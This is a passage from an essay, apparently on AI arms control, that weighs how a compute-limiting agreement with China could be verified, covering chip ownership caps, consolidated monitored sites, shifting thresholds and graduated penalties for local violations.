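A cap on chip ownership would need fewer checks than a limit on training. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier would not have to know how anyone used the chips, only that no large collection was missing from the declarations. Chinese companies would therefore not have to reveal their code and data. But the cap would restrict harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

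Some treaty proposals would move chips into a small number of monitored sites, making broad limits easier to check because the verifier would deal with a few local governments and operators instead of hundreds. China would have to take computing centres away from cities that had paid for them. The cities chosen to host the monitored sites would gain, but the others would have strong reason to delay. Beijing could pay them compensation, or it could exempt smaller centres and accept a less complete agreement.

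Any threshold would also need regular revision. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing power needed for dangerous abilities to fall over time, so more organisations will be able to break a limit with smaller facilities. An agreement that begins with ten developers could later have to cover hundreds of companies, many of them in cities that no foreign inspector has visited. This is a reason to start while frontier AI still depends on a few large sites, even if the first checks are crude.

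Several provisions could make an agreement fit a divided state better. It could require China to name one body with the power to enter any declared site, including those of companies with powerful patrons. It could set a deadline for answering questions, so that disputes between ministries could not excuse a failure to answer. It could also treat a local violation less severely if Beijing reported it, opened the site and corrected the problem within, say, 30 days.

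That leniency would give Beijing a reason to look for violations and admit them. It would also tempt Beijing to tolerate local evasion, since China could keep the benefits until somebody noticed and then fix the problem without penalty. The agreement could reduce this temptation by making the consequences heavier with each violation, whoever was to blame. A foreign government could then respond to a third or fourth violation without first proving what Xi had known about it.
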